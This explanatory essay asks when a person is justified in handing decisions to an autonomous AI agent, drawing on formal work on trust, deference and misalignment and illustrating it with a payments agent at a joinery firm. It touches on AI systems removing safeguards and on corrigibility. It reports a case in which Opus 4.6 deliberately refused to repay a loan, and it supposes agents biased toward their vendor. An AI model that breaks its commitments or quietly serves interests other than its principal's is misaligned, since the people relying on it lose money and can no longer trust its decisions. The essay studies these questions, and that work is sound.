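# When could people justifiably hand decisions to an autonomous agent?

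## What does it mean to hand a decision to an agent, and what would justify it?

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and decide. One of its main questions is what would have to be true of an autonomous system for a person to be right to trust it to decide things on their behalf. Philosophers have asked a similar question about deferring to experts, and economists have modelled when an owner should leave a choice to a better-informed manager. The question now also arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people increasingly use AI systems to assist with tasks once reserved for humans, or even to take those tasks over. Below, the principal is the person or group who may hand a decision over, and the agent is the system that may receive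 it.

Suppose the owner of a small joinery firm installs an AI agent with access to the firm's email and accounts. For the first few months the agent recommends which bills to pay and when, and the owner makes the payments. Later the agent sets up each payment and the owner presses a button to release it. Eventually the owner gives the agent the bank credentials and a monthly limit, and finds out what it paid by reading the statement.

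When the agent only gives advice, the owner weighs its recommendation herself and can reject it because of something the agent doesn't know, such as a dispute with the varnish supplier. If the agent needs her approval for each act, she has a veto, but the veto is only as useful as her checking. An owner who approves sixty payments in five minutes has effectively delegated the decisions, and even a careful owner can't use a veto to make a good payment that the agent never proposed. Under full delegation, the agent chooses and acts without approval, so a mistake costs the firm money before anyone has looked at it. Delegation can also enlarge the agent's reach, meaning the set of acts available to it. An agent with the payment credentials can pay in time to get a discount that expires at midnight, but it can also send money to an account the owner has never heard of.

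### When trust is justified

The owner may feel confident about handing over the credentials for many different reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) separates trust, an attitude of the person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. The paper calls any stated behaviour, such as paying only genuine invoices, a "contract", and a system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted, on the paper's definition, when trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's actual ability to keep the contract would also change the person's trust.

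Their example is a polished interface, which often accompanies a capable model because a generous budget tends to produce both. But a user who trusts the system because of its interface would keep trusting it if someone quietly degraded the model. They cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

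The definition suggests an experiment, which Jacovi and colleagues describe. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, change how trustworthy it actually is (by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle), and then measure people's trust again. The amount their trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. At the joinery firm, a bookkeeper might swap in a version of the agent that misses one duplicate invoice in five and see whether the owner becomes more careful.

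This is a good test of whether trust responds to the right thing, but it doesn't show whether the level of trust is right. An owner could become slightly warier of the worse version and still trust both versions far too much. Trust is justified when good reasons about the agent support the willingness to delegate and the level of trust is right. Trust that works out only by luck isn't justified. Jacovi and colleagues allow that a trustworthy system can attract unwarranted trust. Nothing goes wrong in that case, but the user would have fared badly with a worse system that had the same interface.

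Raising a principal's confidence is therefore worthwhile only where her reasons for it reflect the agent's real properties. People misuse a system they trust too much, and they fail to use a helpful one if they trust it too little. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models the effect of mistaken confidence. A person wants an action *a* close to ω + θ, where ω describes the problem and θ her own taste, and her utility from the action is −(*a* − ω − θ)². She can put attention into learning about ω, or delegate to an AI system with no effort. Suppose her θ is 3 and the system gets ω exactly right but acts as if θ were 0. Delegating then gives her a utility of −9. If working on the problem herself would have given her −5, counting both effort and error, she should have done so. But if she believes that the system shares her taste, she expects to lose nothing by delegating,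 so she delegates.

### Beliefs, values and choices

To say what the owner's reasons should be about, it helps to follow one payment through. An invoice for £4,000 arrives from a regular timber supplier, with a 2% discount for payment today and a new account number at the bottom. Either the supplier has changed banks or somebody is impersonating the supplier. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and the agent's credence that the invoice is genuine is, say, 0.95. Paying at once saves £80 if the invoice is genuine and loses £3,920 if it is not. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and for paying at once, counted in pounds, it is

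0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 3,920 = 76 − 196 = −120.

Telephoning the supplier and paying tomorrow has a value of 0, because it gives up the discount but avoids the fraud, so the agent should telephone. With a credence of 0.99, the expected value of paying now would be 79.2 − 39.2 = 40, and the agent should pay now. Paying now becomes the better choice when the credence rises above 0.98.

Now imagine an agent that has the same credence of 0.95 but counts only the discounts it collects on genuine invoices, because its developer trained it to raise that figure. It assigns a value of 76 to paying at once and 0 to waiting, so it pays. This agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something different from what the owner wants.

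A policy specifies what the agent does in response to every possible observation. A policy for handling invoices might include paying if the account number matches the one on file and telephoning if it does not. A decision procedure is the rule by which the agent turns what it believes and values into a choice. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, defines it as a function that takes a subjective state and a set of available actions and returns an action. One example is "Choose the available act with the highest expected utility." An agent that looks up each invoice in a table of rules might treat every invoice the firm has ever received exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, but treat the first invoice of a new kind differently.

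Demski's essay also contrasts two stances in decision theory. The "advice stance" is about what to tell someone who faces a choice, and the "design stance" is about which procedure does well across a wide variety of situations. A principal who is thinking of delegating is closer to the designer, because she will not be there for the individual payments and can only accept or refuse the procedure that will make them.

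### Two formal meanings of trust

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that one party (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) when the trustor would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity. A claim of trust only makes sense relative to a particular set of possible modifications. An owner who can adjust only the monthly limit may be content to leave the agent as it is, but she might change a lot if she could edit its goals.

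Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, start instead from the choice between deciding and delegating. Write *A* for the set of acts on offer in some decision, *B*(*A*) for the act the agent would pick from that set, and *u* for the principal's own utility function. The principal "values" the agent if, for every decision *A* under consideration and every act *a* in it,

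E[*u*(*B*(*A*))] ≥ E[*u*(*a*)],

where E is the average taken with the principal's own credences. By her own lights, she expects the agent's pick to turn out at least as well as any act she could pick herself.

The principal does not need to know what the agent will pick. One of their examples has two equally likely states and two bets. Each bet wins 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other, so both are worth 0 to the principal. The agent shares her payoffs but has better information. Its credence in the true state is 0.8 in one case and 0.9 in the other, so it takes the winning bet either way. Delegating is therefore worth 1 to her, although she cannot say in advance which bet the agent will take.

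An agent can meet one of these two definitions of trust without meeting the other. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people delegate investments to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and medical decisions to doctors who spend less time on the case than they would like. Suppose the payments agent saves the joinery firm £900 a month in discounts and late fees, but runs up £100 a month in avoidable charges on a card network that the agent's vendor owns. The owner is £800 a month better off than when she did the bills herself, and she prefers the agent's decisions to her own, but she would still remove its bias toward that card network if she could. Herrmann and colleagues would count this as valuing the agent, at least for the firm's bills. Under Demski and colleagues' definition, she does not trust the agent if removing that bias is one of the available modifications.

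The gap can also run in the opposite direction. If the only setting the owner can change is one that turns off the fraud check, she will leave the agent alone, even though she may want to make the payments herself. This becomes impossible once the set of modifications is large enough for her to fix in advance what the agent will do in any given situation. If she still doesn't want to modify the agent, she must expect its choice to be at least as good as any she could have fixed, which is the inequality above. The formal model of Demski and colleagues includes modifications of this kind, in which a self-modifying action forces a particular response to a particular observation.

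The principal's position arguably determines which meaning matters more. A customer who can only accept or reject a finished product needs to know whether its decisions will be better than hers. Someone who designs the product, or can demand changes to it, has reason to ask whether any change would improve it. Neither of them needs total trust to hand over a few hundred invoices, since total trust means preferring the other party's credences to one's own in every decision.

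### Where the question comes from

Demski's research programme grew out of a worry that a system successfully built to avoid catastrophic harm might later remove its safeguard, either by modifying itself or by manipulating people. *Understanding Trust* therefore studies when a set of properties "tiles", meaning that an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them over time. The earlier agent has to trust the later one, and a definition of trust between these two also applies to other pairs, of which Demski and colleagues list four.

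When both trustor and trustee are AI systems, the concern is whether desirable properties survive from one version to the next. If they can be any agents at all, trust becomes a general test of rationality. A decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent, and several well-known theories fail this test. With a human as trustor and an AI system as trustee, the question is a version of the alignment problem, namely whether people who built AI systems according to some proposal would have reason to wish they had built them differently. When the AI system is the one trusting the human, the concern is corrigibility, an agent's disposition not to resist or manipulate people who want to correct it or shut it down. An AI system that trusts people in this sense is content to let them act as they choose, even when they choose to modify it.

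Demski ultimately wants to understand a human's trust in an AI system. The research programme begins, however, with "the simpler (already difficult) case" of an agent trusting itself, according to a description for MATS, which matches new AI safety researchers with mentors. We can assume that an agent and its later self share goals and a decision procedure, which leaves the smaller problem of how one decision can rely on another that has yet to happen. But a human principal cannot assume that an AI system shares her goals, so a theorem about self-trust may leave out the part that worries her most. Demski and colleagues say that such theorems have a long way to go before they yield significant practical advice.

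In the same description, Demski argues for using theorems because a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety. Nobody can prove absolute safety from no assumptions, but one can track the assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion. Observation alone generalises less well to intelligent agents than to other things, because such agents can break patterns that would otherwise hold, often deliberately. A payments agent that has caught every forged invoice for a year may start missing them once a fraudster works out how it checks.

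The research programme has changed since the paper. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a sequel, *Communication & Trust*, which drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. A later description for MATS reports a larger change, in which Demski gives perfecting decision theory a lower priority than modelling something closer to what happens in the leading AI laboratories. The new model contains two learning processes, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and the question is when the first should come to trust the second. *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026) sets out the same aim and suggests that the model could help show when recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems, goes well or badly.

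### What a principal has to judge

So before the owner of the joinery firm hands over the credentials, she has to judge whether the agent's beliefs are accurate, whether its values are close enough to hers, and whether both will stay that way.

Beliefs and values are hard to judge separately because different combinations of them can lead to the same act. If the agent pays the doubtful timber invoice, it may share the owner's values and have a credence of 0.99 that the invoice is genuine, or it may have a credence of 0.95 and care only about discounts. The payment looks the same on the statement, but better information about suppliers would help the first agent and do little to make the second one safe. Herrmann and colleagues observe that classic economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI systems. In their framework,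 the principal is uncertain about both the agent's beliefs and its values and has to weigh them together, so enough extra accuracy can make up for some misalignment. They also consider the agent's reach, which the owner can partly control, for instance through the monthly limit.

An agent's beliefs and values may also change over time, since the vendor may update the agent, the agent may go on learning, or it may meet circumstances in which its goals conflict with what it said earlier. *Exploring the Mechanisms Behind Opus 4.6's Refusal to Pay Back Its Loan* (2026) describes a small case with play money. Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, had the long-term goal of maximising its holdings of mana, the currency of the prediction-market site Manifold. It borrowed 5,000 mana and promised to repay it, but did not do so when the loan came due. Another instance of the model, working from summaries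 of the logs, wrote that Opus 4.6 had lost most of the money through risky betting and had then deliberately refused to repay. This is a single case, and the paper offers only its author's personal interpretation. The promise may have been empty from the start, or it may have given way later to the goal of holding more mana. The lender lost money either way, but a principal would want to know which happened, because a good enough inspection on the day of the loan might have exposed an empty promise but could not have detected a change of intention that came later.

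## When is it rational to let an agent's beliefs replace your own?

Suppose, until the next section, that the payments agent at the joinery firm has exactly the same goals as the owner. Any reason she has to keep making the decisions herself must then concern its beliefs. The agent has read far more invoices than she has, but it formed its beliefs in its own way, rather than by adding facts to hers, and it may have made mistakes that she would not have made.

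### Free information

It helps to start with an easier case, in which the owner gets extra information and still decides for herself. Paying the doubtful timber invoice today gained £80 if it was genuine and lost £3,920 if it was not. With a credence of 0.95 that it was genuine, she did best to wait, which was worth 0. Now suppose her bank will check, free of charge, whether the name on the new account matches the supplier's. Genuine accounts pass this check 95% of the time and fraudulent ones 10% of the time. If she pays after a pass and waits after a fail, her expected gain in pounds is

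0.95 × 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 3,920 = 72.20 − 19.60 = 52.60.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and everything else we know. If both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, why should we use the second when we bet? The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that free information never lowers expected utility.

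Good's answer was that betting on the second has the higher expected utility. Write *g*(*j*, *k*) for the probability that an observation has result *k*, multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that result. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the results, while someone who looks first can pick the best act for each. The proof then needs only the fact that

Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*j*, *k*).

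After any result, she can still choose the act she would have chosen without looking, so looking can't make her worse off in expectation. It makes her better off in expectation unless the same act is best whatever the result. She may still be unlucky, since a fraudulent account sometimes passes the check.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* makes several assumptions of the proof explicit. The owner must be sure that she will update in the standard way, moving to the credences she already had conditional on the result, and that she will then choose the best act. Observing something also must not change it. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by striking it, which uses it up.

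Another assumption is that the possible results exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions. At a glance, you can tell the position only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, you think each bet is worth 50 cents and refuse both. After looking, you become two-thirds confident that the position is even, because two of the three remaining positions are, and you buy the losing bet. The same thing happens wherever the hand points. You can work this out in advance, so you shouldn't look.

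The example depends on a disputed view of perception, according to which you can't tell exactly what your evidence is. If you could, you would infer that the hand is at 53. The theorem can also fail for people who are averse to risk in ways that expected utility theory forbids. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that it does not extend to people with imprecise credences.

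If the agent started from the owner's credences and updated them on accurate information of the kind Good had in mind, his theorem would show that she could delegate to it. But she would rather not use even the beliefs she herself will have after a glance at the clock. If the agent has a different history from hers, she needs another way to test whether its beliefs are better than her own.

### Copying an expert

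Philosophers call the party with the better beliefs the expert. Write π for the principal's credences and *P* for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. The best-known principle of deference is Reflection:

π(*q* | *P* = ρ) = ρ(*q*), for every claim *q*.

One rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt the expert's credences, ρ, once you learn what they are. This works when the expert is certain of being the expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) focuses on "modest" experts, who are not certain that their own credences are the expert's.

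Suppose the vendor supplies two models, A and B, and knows which is more reliable but has told nobody, including the models. The expert is the more reliable model, and the owner has equal credence that it is A or B. The table gives two versions, one with a modest expert worth listening to and one with a misguided expert.

| More reliable model | Owner's credence in this case | Modest expert's credence that it is A | Misguided expert's credence that it is A |
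|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the owner learns that the modest expert's credence in A is 0.9, she can tell that the expert is model A, so her own credence in A should be 1, but Reflection requires it to be 0.9. The same conflict arises with any modest expert, because the probability that *P* = ρ, given that *P* = ρ, is 1, and a modest expert with credences ρ assigns *P* = ρ a probability below 1. Yet this expert favors the true possibility in both rows, and the owner would still do well to listen to it.

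New Reflection repairs the principle by first conditioning the expert on being the expert:

π(*q* | *P* = ρ) = ρ(*q* | *P* = ρ).

When the owner learns that the expert is model A, she has information that model A lacks. She should therefore adopt the credences that model A would have if it had this information too. Model A would then be certain that it was the more reliable model.

The misguided expert also passes this test. In that version of the story, each model is 80% confident that the other is more reliable. Either would become certain of the truth on learning that it was the expert, so New Reflection holds, but neither will be told. Suppose the owner must cancel one subscription, and she gains 1 if she keeps the more reliable model and loses 1 if she keeps the other. Choosing for herself has an expected value of 0. If the vendor acts on the expert's credences, it will keep the wrong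 model in both rows, and she will lose 1 for certain.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between the two, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

E_π[*X* | E_P[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*,

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E_P the expert's. If she learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least *t*, her own estimate should be at least *t* as well.

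Dorst explains in *Evidence* why a threshold works better than an exact figure. Learning that the modest expert's credence in A is exactly 0.2 rules out a credence of 0.9, so it counts against A. Learning that it is at least 0.2 rules out only lower values, so it can't count against A in this way.

The modest expert passes. For thresholds up to 0.2, the owner learns nothing and her credence in A stays at 0.5. For thresholds above 0.2 and up to 0.9, she becomes certain of A. The expert also passes the check for B in the same way, and with only two possibilities, every other quantity is one of these two on a different scale. The misguided expert fails at a threshold of 0.8, because an expert that is at least 0.8 confident of A must be model B, so the owner's credence in A falls to 0.

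Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal totally trusts an expert if and only if, in every decision problem, she expects the expert's choice to do at least as well as any option she could pick. The second condition is the inequality that Herrmann and colleagues use to define valuing an agent, applied to all decisions and to a principal and expert who share the same values. The proof covers cases with finitely many possibilities and assumes that both parties' credences obey the laws of probability, which reasoners with limited time can only approximate. A later section discusses trust between such reasoners.

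Preferring the expert's decisions requires Total Trust. Suppose that Total Trust fails for some *X* and *t*, and that the choice is between *X* and a fixed sum *s*, slightly below *t*, such that the expert takes *X* exactly when its estimate is at least *t*. When the expert takes *X*, the principal expects less than *s* from it, and otherwise she gets *s*, so she should take *s* herself and not delegate. With the misguided expert, suppose that *X* pays 1 if A is more reliable and nothing otherwise, and that *s* is 0.5. The expert takes *X* only when B is more reliable, when it pays nothing, so delegating is worth 0.25, compared with 0.5 for taking the sum.

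Conversely, suppose Total Trust holds and the expert chooses between two options. It picks the first when its estimate of the first's value minus the second's is at least 0. Total Trust implies that, given this pick, the principal also expects the first to do at least as well as the second. The same reasoning applies when the expert picks the second, so the principal can't expect to gain by committing to either option in advance.

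Longer menus need another step, because the expert's choice now depends on several comparisons. Suppose the principal totally trusts the expert but expects some fixed option to beat delegation. Then the expert must have at least one possible opinion on which that option is expected to beat delegation. Each possible opinion has a favourite option and includes an estimate of how much that favourite would gain over delegation. Take the opinion for which this estimate is largest, and call its favourite *O*. The estimate is positive, and any opinion with a different favourite must give *O* a lower one, because it ranks *O* below its own favourite. There is therefore some positive threshold that the estimated gain from *O* reaches only when the expert favours *O*. In those cases delegation also selects *O*, so the true gain is 0, which violates Total Trust and contradicts the assumption.

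Total Trust has to cover quantities such as profits as well as claims that are true or false. Dorst conjectured that a principle about claims, and claims conditional on other claims, would be enough, but Husic and Fitelson used a computer to find a counterexample. In it, the principal gives three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble gains 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert passes every test about claims, but it estimates the gamble's value at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which possibility is actual, so it always accepts a gamble on which the principal expects to lose 0.26.

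An expert's doubts about itself can also rule out total trust by anyone, so an agent's admission of uncertainty is not enough to justify letting it decide. For example, suppose the expert is whichever of three models is the most reliable, and each model has a credence of 1/2 that it is the one. A and C divide the rest of their credence equally between the other two. If B gives 5/16 to A and 3/16 to C, a principal who thinks the three equally likely to be best can totally trust the expert. If B gives 6/16 to A and 2/16 to C, no principal can. In that case, only B would accept a bet that gains 5 if A is the most reliable, loses 1 if B is, and loses 10 if C is. A principal who followed the expert would therefore accept the bet only when B is the expert, which is when it loses 1.

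### Is a more accurate agent good enough?

Dorst and colleagues show that you should let an expert decide if you expect its beliefs to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. A measure counts as reasonable here if everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular number they could give, so nobody has a reason to misreport. You totally trust an expert about a quantity if and only if you expect its estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on all such measures.

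A better score on one measure of accuracy, even a respected one like squared error, is not enough to justify replacing your beliefs with the agent's. One of their examples can be adapted to the joinery firm. The owner's credence that a certain payment is fraudulent is 0.2. The agent's credence is 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0.4 if it is not. Her expected squared error is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, so the agent is more accurate by this measure.

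Now suppose that freezing the account saves £65 if there is a fraud and costs £35 if there is not. At a credence of 0.4 the agent expects to gain £5 from freezing it, and at 1 it expects to gain £65, so it always freezes the account. The owner expects to lose £15 as a result. If she could see the agent's credence before deciding, she would know for certain whether there was a fraud. The agent has excellent information, but for this decision she should not let it act on its own credence. Average benchmark accuracy can hide the same problem, because errors that hardly affect the score may still change the agent's decision.

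### The overconfident forecaster

The blog post *Local Trust*, which draws on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives an example in which an expert is miscalibrated but you should still let her decide. The expert, Alice, forecasts rain with 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% confidence. The second and third columns below give your credences about her forecasts, and the last two follow from them.

| Alice's forecast | Chance she gives it | Chance of rain given exactly this forecast | Given at least this forecast | Given at most this forecast |
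|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% | 75% | 35.7% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Your overall credence in rain is 1/15 + 7/30 + 1/10 = 40%. A forecast of exactly 75% moves you to only 70%, so Reflection fails. But if you learn that her forecast is at least 75%, your credence in rain is

(1/15 + 7/30) ÷ (1/15 + 1/3) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75%,

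which just meets the threshold. The 100% threshold is also met exactly, since you become certain of rain when Alice is. The two lower thresholds leave more room: at least 25% takes you to 50%, and at least 0% leaves you at 40%. The figures in the last column are never above the forecasts beside them, so the inequality also holds in the downward direction. A threshold between two forecasts, such as 60%, picks out the same cases as the next forecast up and is easier to meet.

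A bet wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it doesn't. On your own you would refuse it and get nothing. Alice accepts it when her forecast is 75% or 100%. You expect to lose £2 after a forecast of 75% and win £28 after one of 100%, so letting her decide is worth −2/3 + 28/15 = £1.20. When her forecast is 75%, she accepts a bet that you would turn down if you knew her forecast, but the gains when she is certain outweigh these expected losses.

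At 75%, however, the requirement is only just met. If rain followed that forecast 69% of the time, your credence in rain given that Alice's forecast is at least 75% would drop to about 74.2%. You would then do better to refuse a bet with a break-even point between that figure and 75% than to let her decide. All these numbers are your own credences about Alice, so the theorem establishes what you should do given what you believe about her. If you have overestimated how often it rains when she is confident that it will, you may prefer her decisions without being justified in trusting her.

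You could do better by hearing the forecast and making up your own mind. You would then accept the bet only when Alice was certain, which is worth 28/15, or about £1.87. *Local Trust* makes the general point that your credence after hearing the expert is better than the expert's credence, which is better than your credence before. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a similar view of AI systems. It proposes treating their outputs as part of one's total evidence, and argues that letting them replace one's own reasons is especially risky when the system is opaque and nothing signals when it fails. That is good advice for an owner who has one doubtful invoice and time to check it. It is less useful when a discount expires at midnight, or when she has sixty invoices and would approve them all without reading them. Her practical choice is then between the agent's credences and her own uninformed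 ones, which is the comparison that Total Trust settles.

### Trust on some questions only

Herrmann and colleagues remark that total trust is rarely satisfied in practice and that most deference is local, covering only some questions. You might defer to an agent about rain, for example, but not about investments. Local trust applies the threshold inequality only to quantities that the answers to those questions settle. For a single quantity *X*, such as whether it rains, you have to check the inequality in both directions. Total trust covers the downward direction automatically because it applies to minus *X* as well as to *X*.

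If an expert is certain that it is the expert and you totally trust it about everything, you must also satisfy Reflection, which means adopting its probabilities as your own. This doesn't follow if you trust the expert only on certain questions. Even if Alice has no doubts about her own expertise, you can trust her about rain without adopting her probability of rain.

Local trust justifies local delegation on a yes-or-no question, because as the expert's credence rises, their choice from any menu of options changes in a fixed order, and each switch is a choice between two options of the kind already covered. For questions with more possible answers, Dorst and colleagues showed that preferring the expert's decisions implies local trust, but in 2021 they could only conjecture that local trust implies preferring the expert's decisions.

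The bigger practical difficulty is that decisions rarely depend on one question. Whether to pay the timber supplier today depends on whether the invoice is genuine, and perhaps on whether the firm will have enough cash for Friday's wages. If the owner trusts the agent about forged invoices but not about cash flow, she can use its credence that the invoice is genuine and make the decision herself. To hand over the decision, she has to trust the agent on everything that determines how the payment turns out, or limit it to payments too small to affect the wages.

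### When the forecast changes the outcome

Good's theorem assumes that observing the world doesn't change it. Pruss (2026) points out that it therefore doesn't apply directly to an experiment that makes something happen, such as an extra coin toss, and then reveals the result. A forecast can also change what happens. Suppose the joinery firm has a £1,000 deposit with a supplier that has a 10% chance of failing if no forecast is published. If the agent publishes a forecast of 90%, the supplier's other customers cancel their orders, and its chance of failing rises to 90%. The forecast is perfectly calibrated and passes the threshold test. But without it the deposit was worth £900 in expectation, and afterwards the best the owner can do is withdraw early for, say, £600. According to Wheeler, the usual defence of Good's principle is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning.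 One can count the lost £300 as such a cost, but the owner still has to notice it, and can't do so by checking the agent's accuracy.

The outcome can also depend on who decides. In a case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would take without any evidence, and puts a dollar in that one. Someone who saw where the dollar went offers you a note that you think is 90% likely to name the right box. You are certain to get the dollar if you ignore the note, but you expect only 90 cents if you follow it or let its writer choose for you. Beforehand you have no idea which box holds the dollar, so the writer's beliefs are more accurate than yours, and a calculation that treated the dollar's location as independent of your choice would value each box at 50 cents and favor delegating.

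Something similar can happen when a business lets an agent pay its bills. Suppliers and fraudsters may behave differently once they learn about the agent. The owner therefore has to judge how accurate the agent's beliefs are likely to be after she delegates, and what she saw while it was only giving advice may be a poor guide.

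## How closely must the agent's values match yours?

The owner of the joinery firm can't really assume that the payments agent shares her goals, but she may be wise to let it pay the bills even if it favours its vendor's card network. How much misalignment she can accept depends on which decisions she hands over and what else the agent could do with the access she gives it.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

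Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent by how well its beliefs fit the facts (accuracy), how closely its goals match the principal's (alignment) and which decisions and acts are open to it (reach). In their formal model, the principal has credences π over a finite set of possible states of the world and a utility function *u*. In each state ω, the agent has its own credences P_ω and utility function V_ω, and it picks the act that maximizes expected utility under P_ω and V_ω. Accuracy depends on how P_ω compares with the actual state, and alignment on how V_ω compares with *u*. They represent reach with two probability distributions over decisions, μ_self for those the principal would face if she kept control and μ_delegate for those the agent would face in her place.

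Because P and V vary with the state, a principal who is unsure of the state is also unsure what the agent believes and wants. For example, the owner might have 0.9 credence that the agent cares only about the firm's money and 0.1 that it also favours the card network. The framework accounts for both accuracy and alignment in one figure, the utility the principal expects from delegating, rather than measuring each on its own scale.

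### Delegating every decision

When principal and agent share the same values, valuing the agent (expecting its pick to be at least as good as any of her own in every decision) amounts to Total Trust. Herrmann and colleagues prove what it requires when their values may differ. Write τ for a full description of what the agent believes and values, and E_τ and V_τ for the averages and utilities it then uses. If the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, the principal values it if and only if, for every τ she considers possible and every pair of acts *a* and *b*,

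if E_π[*u*(*a*) | τ] > E_π[*u*(*b*) | τ], then E_τ[V_τ(*a*)] > E_τ[V_τ(*b*)].

In other words, if she learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted, and then preferred one act to another, the agent would already have the same preference.

This is enough because, when the condition holds, the agent picks an act for each τ that the principal, if she knew τ, would consider no worse than any other on the menu. On average, the agent therefore does at least as well for her as any act she could fix in advance.

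The proof that the condition is necessary shows why it is so strict. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is biased, and that a biased agent treats any card payment as £3 better than it really is. A certain bill costs £2 more by card. The owner can either choose between two standing instructions herself or delegate the choice to the agent. The first instruction is "If the agent is biased, pay this bill by bank transfer; otherwise leave it alone." The second replaces "bank transfer" with "card". The two have different results only if the agent is biased, and a biased agent picks the second. Delegating therefore gives the owner an expected loss of 1% of £2, or 2p, compared with picking the first instruction herself. So even a small and improbable bias rules out a policy of delegating all decisions, however accurate the agent is.

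The proof needs the set of possible decisions to be rich enough to include odd choices like this one. It also needs two technical conditions, on how the agent breaks ties and on acts whose results are the same in every state. Real bills rarely come with clauses about the payer's motives, and with a narrower set of decisions the principal can tolerate lasting disagreement. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, your credence in rain is 0.5, and someone will offer you a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price you don't yet know. The agent's credence is 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.4 if it isn't. At prices between 40p and 60p, it buys only winning tickets. At lower prices it always buys and at higher prices it never does, just as you would. You should therefore let it decide, whatever the price. Yet if the price were 90p and you learned that its credence was 0.6, you would know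 that rain was certain and want the ticket, while the agent would turn it down.

The framework treats both parties as ideal maximisers of expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks may not fit this description, but they regard the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty. If delegating everything takes near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and its reasoning is transparent, delegating to an opaque system is unlikely to be easier.

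### Delegating in one context

For a particular context, the principal can average over the decisions she is likely to face. Herrmann and colleagues work this out for gambles that someone can accept or reject. A gamble *g* pays the principal *g*(ω) in state ω if she accepts it, and rejecting it pays 0. It is a mistake to accept a gamble that loses or to reject one that would have won. If μ gives the probability of facing each gamble, the expected loss from a decision rule *D* is

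L_μ(*D*) = Σ_ω π(ω) ∫ |*g*(ω)| dμ(*g*),

where the integral covers the gambles on which *D* makes a mistake in state ω. If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no greater than hers. This gives the same answer as comparing expected payoffs, because the loss is what a perfect chooser would win minus what the rule actually earns.

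In one of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and Alice can open it and take the contents or leave it shut. Opening is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Her expected loss is about 1.67, because a third of the time the box contains −5 and she should have left it shut. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before he chooses. If he shared Alice's values, this would cut the expected loss to 1.33. But half the time he values opening the box at 4 more than she does, and the rest of the time at 3 less, which raises the expected loss to 1.75. Alice should keep the decision, because Bob's misalignment adds 0.42 to her expected loss and his extra information removes only 0.33.

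Herrmann and colleagues make a mistake in a second example. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Alice would never open it, since its average value is −$12.50. Bob again rules out one wrong value, but he counts each gain or loss at the square root of its size, so the possible loss of $400 deters him less than it deters her. Letting him choose is worth $22.92 to her on average, before his $50 fee. The paper concludes that she should still delegate. But in its own list of outcomes, where she pays the fee only when he opens the box, she loses $2.08 on average, and she would lose nothing by leaving the box closed.

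When delegating changes which gambles come up, they subtract gains from losses. The gain G_μ(*D*) is the expected winnings from gambles that the rule correctly accepts, and on their test the principal should delegate if L − G is no higher for the agent, under μ_delegate, than for herself, under μ_self. This test can give the wrong answer because it penalises a rule for every win it misses, even when rejecting the gamble was sensible. Suppose the principal would face a sure gain of 1. The agent would face a sure gain of 3 half the time, and otherwise a gamble with an equal chance of winning 8 or losing 10, which it sensibly rejects. The agent earns 1.5 on average and she earns 1, but its score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and hers is −1, so on this test she should not delegate. She would do better to compare the expected payoffs directly.

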